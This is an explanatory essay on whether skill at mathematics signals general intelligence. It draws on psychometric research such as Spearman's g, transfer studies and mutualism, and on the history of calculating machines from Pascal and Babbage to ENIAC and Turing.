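# Does skill at mathematics or science show general intelligence? What the history of problem-solving machines says

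## What is general intelligence, and why does mathematical skill point to it in people?

People who are good at mathematics are usually good at other mental work too. A teacher who hears that a new pupil is the best mathematician in her year will expect the girl to read well and learn quickly, and will mostly be right. Over the last two centuries machines have taken on arithmetic, calculus, proofs, chess and Go, and in 2026 some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Along the way some people reasoned the same way about machines, and concluded that a machine with one of these skills must be close to having other mental skills too. Others replied that the machine could do that one thing and nothing else.

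Whether mathematical skill points to general intelligence in machines depends on why it does so in people. Psychologists have studied that question for more than a century, and they agree much more about the facts than about the explanation.

### What the words mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system, such as a pocket calculator, is a machine that can do only the one kind of task it was built for. Transfer is improvement at one task that comes from learning another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the two tasks are closely related and far transfer when they are barely related. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives switching from one make of smartphone to another as an example of near transfer, and going between mathematics and Latin as an example of far transfer.

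Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most mental tasks that people can do. This definition is loose, but no stricter one is generally agreed on. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) attributes this partly to the companies that build the leading models, because many of the definitions come from them and become tied to what their own products do best. One definition, common in surveys of experts, is a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Others require a measurable effect on the whole economy, or the ability to act independently and cope with new situations. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people using the term to mean different things.

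Defining general intelligence as "human-level" does not make it precise either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people vary enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no standard list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. This is a fair objection to the definition's precision, but there are still clear cases on both sides of a vague boundary, and a pocket calculator is clearly not generally intelligent.

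Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to fix the reference point. Their yardstick is a well-educated adult, whose abilities they divide into ten, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of mental testing). Each ability counts for 10%. Mathematics is one of the ten, and it stops at calculus, so a machine that proved new theorems would gain no more from it than a machine that could do good college-entry mathematics. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, with a total of 57%. Anyone who scores a machine like this has no need to infer the other nine abilities from the first, because they test each one. (The equal weights are a choice. Someone who thinks reasoning matters far more than hearing would arrive at a different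 total.)

Hardly anyone tests people on all ten. A few scores are used to estimate the rest, and the justification for this goes back to school marks from the start of the twentieth century.

### Spearman's school marks

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman examined whether different mental abilities go together. He ranked the pupils of a preparatory school in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and tested how finely they could tell two musical tones apart. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two rankings match perfectly, and at 0 a pupil's place in one doesn't help you guess their place in the other.

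Every correlation was positive. Mathematics correlated at 0.70 with classics, 0.67 with French, 0.64 with English and 0.51 with music. These results went against the more usual view, which Spearman noted in a footnote, that mathematics was an entirely independent faculty. The psychiatrist Möbius had just defended that view, citing evidence that mathematical talent went with the development of the upper outer edge of the eye socket, especially the left.

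Spearman also noticed a pattern in the sizes of the correlations, and the g factor comes out of that pattern. Suppose that each pupil's score in a subject is the sum of two parts, one that depends on something common to all the subjects (call it g) and one peculiar to that subject:

score = loading × g + the rest

The loading is the correlation between the subject and g. If the leftover parts have nothing to do with each other, then the correlation between any two subjects is simply the product of their loadings. It follows that classics and mathematics should stand in the same ratio whatever third subject we compare them with, because the third subject's loading cancels. Spearman's own figures allow a check:

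| Third subject | Correlation with classics | Correlation with mathematics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.47 |

Three of the four ratios nearly agree, but the fourth differs. Where the pattern holds, a loading can be calculated from three correlations. For mathematics, using classics and French, the square of the loading is 0.70 × 0.67 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.57, which gives a loading of 0.75. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman arrived at 0.86, between music (0.70) and classics (0.99). Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this work, estimates loadings for many tests at once. The g factor is a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. We cannot tell from the correlations what,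 if anything, inside people's heads corresponds to it.

Spearman's evidence was thin by later standards, since his chief correlation rested on 22 pupils. He also overstated his case in claiming that dissimilar abilities have nothing in common except the one general function. In real test batteries, some groups of tests, such as verbal tests, correlate more closely with each other than g alone would explain. But his main finding, that scores on mental tests correlate positively, has held up. Even van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), who do not believe that g is a cause, describe these correlations in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* as well established, whatever the task and in a variety of populations.

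### How much a mathematics score predicts

If a mathematics test loads 0.8 on g and a vocabulary test loads 0.7, the two tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. People who score 3 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, roughly one person in 740, would have an expected g of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected vocabulary score would be 0.7 × 2.4, or about 1.7, standard deviations above the mean.

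That is a strong prediction, since a score 1.7 standard deviations above the mean is higher than those of about 95 people in 100. But it is much less extreme than the mathematics score it is based on, and individuals vary widely around it. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in fifty of these superb mathematicians has a below-average vocabulary. Spearman knew of similar cases, such as the best musician in his school, who was "far from standing high intellectually". The calculating prodigies are a more famous example.

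The loadings in this example are close to real ones. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children who took a battery of reasoning tests at 11 and national examinations at 16. The g factor from the reasoning tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor of examination results. g at 11 accounted for 58.6% of the differences in mathematics results, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. The first two shares correspond to correlations of about 0.77 and 0.69. Mathematics had the highest share of the 25 subjects, so it is about the best single indicator of g among school subjects. Because the children took the reasoning tests five years before the examinations, their examination results could not have shaped their g scores.

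American data show a similar pattern with a different test. *Scholastic Assessment or g?* (Frey and Detterman, 2004) examined the SAT, a college admission test with a mathematical and a verbal half. It extracted g from the ten parts of a military aptitude battery taken by nearly 12,000 young people. Among the 917 who had also taken the SAT, g and SAT scores correlated at 0.82. Both tests may largely measure what people have learned at school, so the second half of the work used Raven's matrices, a wordless test of working out how a pattern of shapes continues. Among 104 students at a private university, Raven's and SAT scores had a lower correlation of 0.48.

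Much of that drop probably comes from who the students were. Their SAT scores averaged 1372, compared with 854 in the first group, and were closely bunched. When everyone in a group is good, chance has more effect on their ranking, and correlations shrink. Professional basketball players would show little connection between height and skill for the same reason. After a standard correction for this, Frey and Detterman estimated the correlation at 0.72. In this second group, nearly all the predictive power came from the mathematical half of the SAT, though a wordless puzzle test may favour that half. Frey (2019), in *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, reports that researchers have since replicated the link between the SAT and general ability many times.

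Skill at chess is a much weaker sign of general intelligence than most people would guess. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability, which accounts for about 6% of the differences in skill between players. By the arithmetic above, a player 3 standard deviations better than the average of such a group should be about 0.7 standard deviations above it in general ability, less than half of what the mathematics score predicted for vocabulary. The correlation was highest with numerical ability (0.35) and lowest with visual and spatial ability (0.13). For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, it was 0.32 among young players and only 0.11 among adults.

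The link was weaker among ranked players partly because they varied less in strength than chess players at large. Burgoyne and colleagues also could not separate the effect of age from that of skill, since all the adults were ranked and most of the young people were not. Another analysis that Sala and Gobet summarise found that people who play chess still score about half a standard deviation above people who don't. The link might also fade as players improve because masters rely largely on having learned tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, knowledge that is useless for anything else.

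### Learning chess or music does not seem to make people cleverer

Chess skill could correlate with general ability because chess trains the mind, or because able people take up chess and do well at it. If training were the reason, we might hope that a machine that had mastered one hard subject had also gained some general ability.

Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments in which children received lessons in chess or music, or training in working memory (holding information in mind while using it), and then took tests of other skills. Overall, these children outscored the comparison children by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. The gains for music and working memory were much smaller when the comparison children also did a new activity, which controls for the excitement of novelty and the expectation of improving. Music lessons produced a gain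 of 0.25 against children who carried on as usual, but only 0.03 against children with an alternative activity. For working memory, the gain fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess experiment gave the comparison children an alternative activity, and its effect was 0.10, so the chess result is the least certain of the three.

Working-memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by almost half a standard deviation whichever comparison group the researchers used. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs, and that these pursuits are linked to intelligence because brighter people are more likely to take them up and excel at them.

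Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, dispute this for music. They reanalysed the data from a later paper by Sala and Gobet and found an effect of 0.234. They argue that Sala and Gobet had excluded near-transfer results for the music groups but included them for the active comparison groups. If they are right, music may be a partial exception, but they also describe the pooled results for chess, video games, brain training and working memory as negative. None of these experiments taught mathematics, so applying their results to it relies on analogy, but the analogy is reasonable. If a child who is good at mathematics is also good at other things, that is probably due mostly to something she already had rather than to learning mathematics.

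### Three explanations of the correlations

The oldest explanation for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others is a single common cause. Spearman later thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and more recent candidates include processing speed, working memory capacity, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. On this view, people differ in some one quantity that each person uses for every task, so scores on different tests rise and fall together. Van der Maas and colleagues grant that there is ample evidence for the importance of these factors, but point out that after a century of research, none has been generally accepted as the single cause.

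Godfrey Thomson showed early on that the correlations between test scores do not require a general factor. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to produce tables that looked like Spearman's, and concluded that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with a general factor and with none. He later developed this into the idea that the mind contains a great many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that every test draws on a sample of them.

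This explanation also produces the correlation in the vocabulary example. Say each person throws 100 dice, and the mathematics score is the total of 64 dice chosen at random, while the vocabulary score is the total of 49 chosen the same way. On average, the two totals will share about 31 dice (64% of 49). The correlation between the scores is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of 64 × 49, which is 31.4 ÷ 56, or 0.56. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 gave the same correlation, but here no die is more general than any other. People who do well on both tests have thrown high numbers on the dice that count towards both scores.

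Critics of Thomson's theory raised three objections, which van der Maas and colleagues review. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, though they should draw on few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which look like nearly the same task, correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, though damage to a shared stock of bonds should cause general harm. The theory lost much of its following because of these objections, but it has since revived. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that a modern version is statistically indistinguishable from the g model. The two imply radically different pictures of how the brain works, but more test scores of the usual kind will not decide between them.

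Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in which mental abilities might support each other's growth. They compared this to small lakes, where clean water may go along with more fish and more kinds of plant. No general lake factor is needed to explain that pattern, because clean water helps the plants, the plants help the fish, and so on in a loop. Similarly, a better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory.

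The model borrows its equation from ecology. If xᵢ is a person's current level in ability i, it grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term is ordinary growth, at a speed aᵢ, towards a ceiling Kᵢ that reflects the person's biological limits for that one ability. The second is the help it gets from the rest, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every ceiling independently, so that a high ceiling for memory implied nothing about the ceiling for language, and they set every M to a mere 0.05. When the abilities had stopped growing, they correlated with one another at about 0.5, and a factor analysis found a single strong g. There was no g in the model.

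A little algebra shows where the correlation comes from. Growth stops when each xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus 0.05 times the sum of the other abilities. Solving that for all sixteen at once gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen ceilings) ÷ 1.05

So each ability ends up as a mixture of its own ceiling and a term that is the same for all of that person's abilities. The shared term produces a correlation of 0.51. Two people can also reach the same high general level in different ways, one through an exceptional memory and the other through language, whereas under a common cause they would both have a high level of that cause.

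Mutualism has the clear advantage of describing how abilities develop. Test performance in the first three years of life barely predicts performance at 18, and the correlation becomes strong only during childhood, as one would expect if abilities start out separate and strengthen each other. The model also implies that a gain in one ability should spread to others, but the couplings are weak. A direct effect of a twentieth of a standard deviation would fall within the margin of error of the music studies, so the poor record of far transfer does not rule out mutualism.

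### Why none of this guarantees anything about a machine

We can predict a person's vocabulary from her mathematical skill without knowing which explanation is right. But the explanation matters when we judge a machine, because each one depends on some fact about how human minds develop, and a machine can be built differently.

On the common-cause account, abilities correlate because whatever varies between people, such as processing speed, serves everything a person does. A chess program on a computer a thousand times faster plays better chess but still has no vocabulary. On Thomson's account, abilities correlate because one brain does all its work with one stock of parts, so any two tasks share some of them. A programmer who writes software to solve integrals can include only the parts that integrals need. Mutualism depends on a child learning to talk, count, remember and plan over the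 same years. When Van der Maas and colleagues ran their simulation with every M set to zero, the correlations vanished. When they considered groups of abilities that helped each other only within the group, several unrelated factors replaced the general factor. A narrow system is a more extreme case than either, because its other abilities never start growing.

None of the three rules out the correlation in machines, either. A system that learns many subjects from a wide range of material might well reuse the same internal parts for several of them, or progress in one subject might help with another. The human figures can't show whether AI systems with higher scores in mathematics also score higher in other subjects, so that has to be measured on AI systems.

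These correlations also call for caution whichever explanation is right, because they describe only differences between people. The worst mathematician in the class can still follow a conversation, recognise a friend across the street and find the way home. Almost every pupil has these abilities, so they hardly affect the correlations, and nobody infers them from a mathematics mark. The teacher expects so much of her new pupil mostly because the pupil is a child, and only partly because of the mark. A machine with the same mark lacks the background that nearly all children share.

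## Did arithmetic once count as a sign of intelligence, and why did it stop?

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people judged a child who was quick at sums much as the teacher judged her new pupil. Carl Friedrich Gauss, later the leading mathematician of his age, was supposedly barely three when he heard his father adding up his workmen's wages, told him that the total was wrong and gave the right one. André-Marie Ampère, later a founder of the science of electromagnetism, did long sums with pebbles at four, before he knew his letters or numerals. Admirers told similar stories about the mathematician Leonhard Euler, and took them as early signs of genius. (The French psychologist Alfred Binet (1894), in *Psychologie des grands calculateurs*, repeats the one about Gauss but isn't sure that it is true.)

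The historian Lorraine Daston's 2017 lecture *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* traces how calculation sank from intellectual to mechanical work between about 1800 and 1970. By the end of the nineteenth century, a talent for mental arithmetic was more likely to lead to the music hall than to intellectual work. She argues that when people saw machines calculate, they concluded that calculating was mindless, rather than that the machines were intelligent.

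### The machines of Pascal and Leibniz

Blaise Pascal began designing an adding machine in 1642, when he was nineteen, to help his father, who dealt with taxes in Normandy and often worked on the figures until two or three in the morning. My Time Machines' *Blaise Pascal* describes how it worked. The user entered each digit by turning a wheel with a stylus. When a wheel passed from 9 to 0, a small fork dropped and pushed the next wheel on by one, so the machine carried automatically. To multiply 24 by 38, however, the user had to work out 32, 160, 120 and 600 from memorized times tables and enter them one after another for the machine to add.

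In *Machine d'arithmetique* (1645), Pascal promised that the machine would do arithmetic "without any work of the mind". He was more exact in comparing it with pen and paper, explaining that it made up for a poor memory by keeping track of carried digits, but the user still had to supply the judgement. According to the historian Peter Dear, Pascal considered mechanical reasoning a contradiction in terms.

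Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted a machine that could multiply automatically. My Time Machines' *Gottfried Leibniz* has a translation of the design he wrote down in 1685. To multiply 365 by 124, the user set 365 once, on three wheels with three, six and five teeth sticking out. One turn of a wheel marked 4 drove those teeth past the adding wheels four times, which gave 1,460. The user then shifted the mechanism by one place and turned the wheel marked 2, which added 7,300. Another shift and a turn of the wheel marked 1 added 36,500. The adding wheels showed the answer, 45,260, and the user had not needed a multiplication table.

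Leibniz thought it "unworthy of excellent men to lose hours like slaves" over calculations that anyone else could do with a machine. He was judging whose time was valuable, and this did not imply that the machine had a mind. But he also hoped to reduce reasoning to calculation, so that two philosophers who disagreed could calculate who was right. If that plan had succeeded, his machine would have been a first step towards one that reasoned.

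Neither machine worked well enough to make many people consider the question. Users of Leibniz's surviving machine have to finish some of the carrying by hand. In the interview *Historicizing the Self-Evident* (Gross, 2020), Daston said that Pascal suggested checking his machine's results by hand, which undermined its purpose.

### Logarithms made like pins

Calculation lost much of its standing through a project that used no machines. In 1791, during the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce new tables of logarithms to celebrate the metric system. With such a table, you can multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms and finding the number whose logarithm is the total. Prony wanted about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, far more than a few mathematicians could calculate in a reasonable time.

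Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, in which each worker does one small part of the job, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with some training in higher mathematics, whom he called algebraists, turned the formulas into numbers and instructions. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the additions and subtractions, about 1,000 a day, and did them all twice to catch mistakes. History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers* puts the number of workers at about ninety and says many had been hairdressers before the Revolution put them out of work, though Daston treats the hairdressers as a legend.

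Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence", who led what he called an automatic existence. This was a manager's impression of his staff, and it is hard to know how he judged their intelligence. Workers who never wondered what the numbers were for may have been less likely to lose their place, or Prony may have assumed that people who did tedious work without complaint were unintelligent. The remark still impressed others. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed the most ambitious calculating machines of the nineteenth century, repeated it many times.

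### How a hard table becomes additions

The workers could help because the method of differences replaces a complicated formula with repeated addition. Babbage liked to demonstrate it with the formula x² + x + 41. In the table below, each first difference is the gap between two consecutive values, and each second difference is the gap between two consecutive first differences.

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
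|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 raises the formula's value by 2x + 2, which itself grows by 2 at each step. So anyone who knows the top row can continue the table without the formula. They add the first difference to the value (41 + 2 = 43), add the second difference to the first difference (2 + 2 = 4), and repeat (43 + 4 = 47, 4 + 2 = 6, 47 + 6 = 53). Each new value takes two additions and no multiplication. The first forty values of this formula are all prime, and a worker could write them out without knowing what a prime number is.

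If the highest power in a formula is x³, the third differences are constant. If it is x⁴, the fourth differences are constant, and so on. Over a short stretch, logarithms come very close to following a formula of this kind, though none fits them exactly. The logarithms of 1000, 1001, 1002 and 1003 rise in steps of 0.000434077, 0.000433644 and 0.000433211. Each step is 0.000000433 smaller than the one before, so a worker could extend the table by subtracting that amount from the last step to get the next one, then adding the new step to the last logarithm.

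This only works for a while. If the worker kept the same second difference all the way to 1100, he would write 3.04126 where the true logarithm is 3.04139, which is useless in a table meant to be right to fourteen places. Someone had to decide how many orders of differences to use, how far each stretch could run, and which numbers to start it with. A mistake in a starting number would spoil every line after it. Most of the difficult mathematics now fell to the mathematicians and the seven or eight algebraists, who had arranged the work so that the other seventy or eighty people did not have to deal with it.

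### What Babbage's engine mechanised

Babbage saw that the workers' part of the job was so uniform that a machine could do it. In 1822 he proposed what became the Difference Engine. It had one column of numbered wheels for the value in the table and another for each order of difference. When the user turned a crank, the machine added each difference to the number next to it, did all the carrying, and so produced the next value. To tabulate x² + x + 41, the user would set the wheels to 41, 2 and 2 and keep turning the crank. Babbage wrote that with such a machine, Prony would have needed people only to copy down the results.

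The engine mechanised the additions. It could not choose the formula, work out the starting differences or judge when a stretch had become too long, so it would have replaced Prony's workers but not his mathematicians or algebraists. Daston thinks people looking for the origins of artificial intelligence in this story pay too much attention to the workers and too little to the algebraists, who broke a hard problem into steps simple enough for other people or a machine to carry out. Computer programmers later did much the same thing.

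Daston told Gross that until late in the nineteenth century, people called calculation mechanical labour even though no machines were involved. Babbage wrote in 1832 that the calculations of Prony's workers "may almost be termed mechanical", though the workers had used nothing more complicated than a quill pen. The word had long been an insult for people who worked with their hands, like the "rude mechanicals" in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Employers who had split calculation into small steps could give it to the cheapest workers available, at first schoolboys and later women. People probably looked down on calculation partly because they looked down on the workers who did it.

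### The machines came late and left plenty to do

The Difference Engine remained, in Daston's words, "a party entertainment". In 1820 the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented the Arithmometer, the first calculating machine robust enough to sell. He and his successors sold only about 500 between 1821 and 1865. Around 18,000 were in use by 1910, but according to a 1933 survey of calculating machines, scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with the help of writing and printed tables. By then, calculation had been losing prestige for over a century.

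Calculation still required intelligence even when the machines were reliable. The British Nautical Almanac, which published tables of the Moon and planets for navigators, began to mechanise around 1930. Its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, recalled that under the old system he could tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and have the finished tables four or five months later. With machines, he had to divide the job among six or seven people and write 100 to 120 sets of instructions. This preparation made up 20% or 30% of the total work. The new methods still cost at least 20% less, mainly because the Almanac could employ less skilled people.

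The machine operators also had to concentrate hard on work that an employer could regard as mindless. French psychologists who studied them in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation and found that the operators could not keep up the necessary concentration for long without rest. Typists could let their minds wander as they worked, but operators who did so made mistakes. Daston points out that psychologists of the period regarded this kind of sustained, deliberate attention as the highest expression of consciousness.

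### Binet's calculating prodigies

Psychologists also studied people who calculated extraordinarily well. In 1892 and 1893, Binet tested Jacques Inaudi, a former shepherd from Piedmont in his mid-twenties who performed calculations in theatres. Inaudi had done sums since he was about six but had learned to read only at around twenty. He could multiply 32,978 by 62,834 in his head in 40 seconds.

To find out how unusual this speed was, Binet compared him with four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store, who had each spent about fourteen years adding up bills. Binet timed them on similar problems but did not race them against Inaudi, though Daston calls this a competition. In one test, they added 1 to each of twenty figures in a column. Inaudi took 11.5 seconds, two of the cashiers took 7 and 8, and students from Binet's laboratory took between 13 and 16. When they added 2,477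 instead, Inaudi took 17 seconds, the same two cashiers 19 and 21.5, and the students 40 to 50. In one set of multiplications with small numbers, the best cashier took 4 seconds and Inaudi 6.4.

The cashiers fell behind only when the numbers were long. Some could multiply three-digit numbers with effort, but none could manage four digits, even with the numbers written in front of them, because they forgot the intermediate results. They could repeat seven to ten digits after hearing them once, which is about normal. Inaudi could memorise about fifty, and he remembered 200 to 400 from a single session. Binet concluded that Inaudi calculated no faster than many professionals, and that his exceptional gifts were his memory for numbers and his power of attention. Even his memory was narrow, since he was poor at remembering letters and sometimes failed to recognise towns where he had already performed.

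Binet also collected earlier cases of prodigies, many of whom seemed to have little ability outside arithmetic. Jedediah Buxton, an English labourer who died in 1762, saw the actor David Garrick in *Richard III* and spent the evening counting the words, which came to 12,445. Zacharias Dase calculated mathematical tables that scientists used, but eminent teachers could not get him to understand the simplest theorem in geometry. Binet concluded that calculators and mathematicians were two distinct groups. He thought that mathematicians who had calculated brilliantly as children had only been passing through a phase, and had probably lost much of the skill later.

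Some calculating prodigies had other abilities too. George Bidder, a mason's son who performed as a child, won a mathematics prize at Edinburgh, became president of the Institution of Civil Engineers and kept his gift for calculation all his life. Pericles Diamandi, the other calculator Binet tested at length, had always been first in his class in mathematics, spoke five languages and wrote novels. Binet also found that Inaudi, though ignorant, had good natural intelligence.

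The way Binet came across his cases would have made the two groups look more separate than they were. A poor boy with no schooling could make a living by calculating on stage, while a gifted boy with a good education could become an engineer or a mathematician and be remembered for that instead. People with one extreme skill are also usually less exceptional at everything else, as the example of mathematics and vocabulary showed. Binet's prodigies show that great skill at arithmetic doesn't guarantee a powerful mind, but they don't show that arithmetic is unrelated to other abilities in ordinary people.

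### Did anyone think the machines had minds?

There is good evidence for Daston's claim that calculating machines lowered people's opinion of calculation without raising their opinion of machines. She cites the historian Matthew Jones, who found that calculating machines rarely led anyone in the eighteenth century to imagine machine intelligence, though some philosophers of the time were fascinated by the idea that matter could think. Mechanical figures that imitated people and animals did much more to encourage such ideas. When an astronomer praised Babbage in the 1820s for replacing "an intellectual process" with a mechanical performance, he was praising Babbage, not the machine's intellect.

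There were exceptions. One of Pascal's contemporaries wrote that he seemed able "to give to brass the power of thought", though the same passage describes the wheels as unthinking and is mainly a compliment to their inventor. Lady Byron saw a working part of the Difference Engine in 1833 and called it a "thinking machine" in a letter, adding that it seemed like one. These were passing remarks, and neither writer argued that the machine could do anything else a thinking person can do. Daston's claim still holds as a description of the usual reaction.

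The machines' contribution is harder to judge. Leibniz looked down on calculation before any machine did it well, and Buxton's neighbours could see that a great calculator might be otherwise unremarkable. Daston herself stresses that Prony's workers had already made the job look mindless. By her account, reliable machines did change the connection between care and accuracy. For centuries, a correct result had been evidence of close attention. By the 1920s, people expected a machine's answer to be more accurate than a person's.

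People were right to conclude that correct sums don't prove understanding, since a machine made of wheels can produce them. But they were wrong to infer that people use no understanding when they calculate, because a person and a machine may reach the same answer in different ways. Even Pascal's and Leibniz's machines handled multiplication differently. Pascal's relied on the user to know the multiplication tables, while Leibniz's multiplied by turning wheels.

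Lady Byron's daughter, Ada Lovelace, gave the most careful early account of what such machines could do. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a later design by Babbage that would have taken its instructions from punched cards and carried out any sequence of arithmetical operations, where the Difference Engine could only follow differences. Babbage never built it. In notes that she published in 1843, Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers and wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. (Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, disputed this in 1950.)

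Lovelace thought that, even with this limit, the engine might do more than arithmetic. She suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes as rules. Its abilities would depend on which tasks people could break down into steps, as Prony's algebraists had done for logarithms, and in 1843 nobody knew how many tasks that would be.

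## What did the public make of the first electronic computers?

In February 1946, a Philadelphia newspaper announced that a calculating machine at the local university "Thinks Faster than Einstein". The machine was ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and it did arithmetic. According to Daston, people who saw earlier machines calculate had concluded that calculating was mindless. But some journalists now wrote as if a machine that did sums this quickly must have something like a mind.

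### ENIAC meets the press

The US Army paid for ENIAC during the Second World War so that it could calculate firing tables faster. Gunners used these tables to aim. Each pairing of a gun and a shell required calculating two to four thousand trajectories, and about 100 human computers, mostly women with college degrees, worked them out on desk calculators. John Mauchly, J. Presper Eckert and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC in November 1945, three months after the war ended. It weighed 30 tons and had over 17,000 vacuum tubes.

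Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, describes how the university and the Army showed the computer to reporters on 14 February 1946. Several leading scientists had thought the project was a waste of money, and its backers wanted public funds for a successor. The mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters that he was going to add 5,000 numbers, then pushed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up.

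Burks then had ENIAC calculate the path of a shell that took 30 seconds to reach its target. Each step of such a calculation uses the shell's position and speed at one moment, and the effects of gravity and air resistance, to work out its position and speed a moment later. A person needed three days for this trajectory, and the best mechanical machine needed half an hour. ENIAC took 20 seconds, less time than a real shell would have taken to land. At those speeds, 100 people would need about three months to calculate a table of 3,000 trajectories, and ENIAC would need about 17 hours.

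Martin analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She noted what journalists called the machine, how they described it and what they said it did. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the usual attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. The *New York World-Telegram* ran the headline "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology", and the *New York Post* ran "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet; But Little Else Stops 'ENIAC'".

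She doesn't report how many headlines fell into each category, and she took her articles from papers gathered for a lawsuit over the machine, so the articles may not be typical. But she reprints 26 headlines from the day after the demonstration. Ten contain the word "brain", though one only calls the machine Mauchly's "brain child". Eight others, including those in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, call it a calculator, a computer or a machine, or just report its speed. Several editors put "brain" in quotation marks, which suggests they didn't mean it literally.

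The people behind the machine tried to correct the impression. The *New York Journal-American* ran the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", but it also printed a caution from the War Department that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking, and that minds like Einstein's would still have to formulate the mathematics. Mauchly said much the same to the *Baltimore Sun*. When a school pupil wrote to him about doing algebra on a computer, he replied that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". Somebody had to work out which arithmetic was needed, as Prony's algebraists had done, and that might take a good deal of advanced mathematics. Mauchly therefore thought bigger machines would make trained mathematicians more necessary.

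In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree tested ENIAC and wrote a sober article about it for *Nature*. *The Times* of London then ran a piece titled "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained, and the paper printed his letter the following week under a heading that called the term misleading. The phrase survived anyway, and not only in newspapers. In the same month, a British government department announced a computer designed at the National Physical Laboratory as "a New Automatic Brain".

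Martin argues that headlines like these shaped the public's view of computers for decades. She may be right, but the surveys she relies on begin in 1963, so they can't show what readers believed in 1946. The headlines can't show this either, because a reader can enjoy one about a magic brain without thinking that the machine has one.

### Jefferson's sonnet

The argument among scientists was more careful. In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where engineers had recently built a computer, gave a lecture called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. He said no machine could feel pleasure at its successes or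 grief when its valves fused.

*The Times* asked Turing, who was working on the Manchester computer, for his opinion. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field the human intellect covers and eventually compete on equal terms. He did not rule out even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

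Turing gave a fuller answer in 1950, in his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remembered the paper as disposing of many philosophical objections, at a time when most scientists were sceptical. (I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes.)

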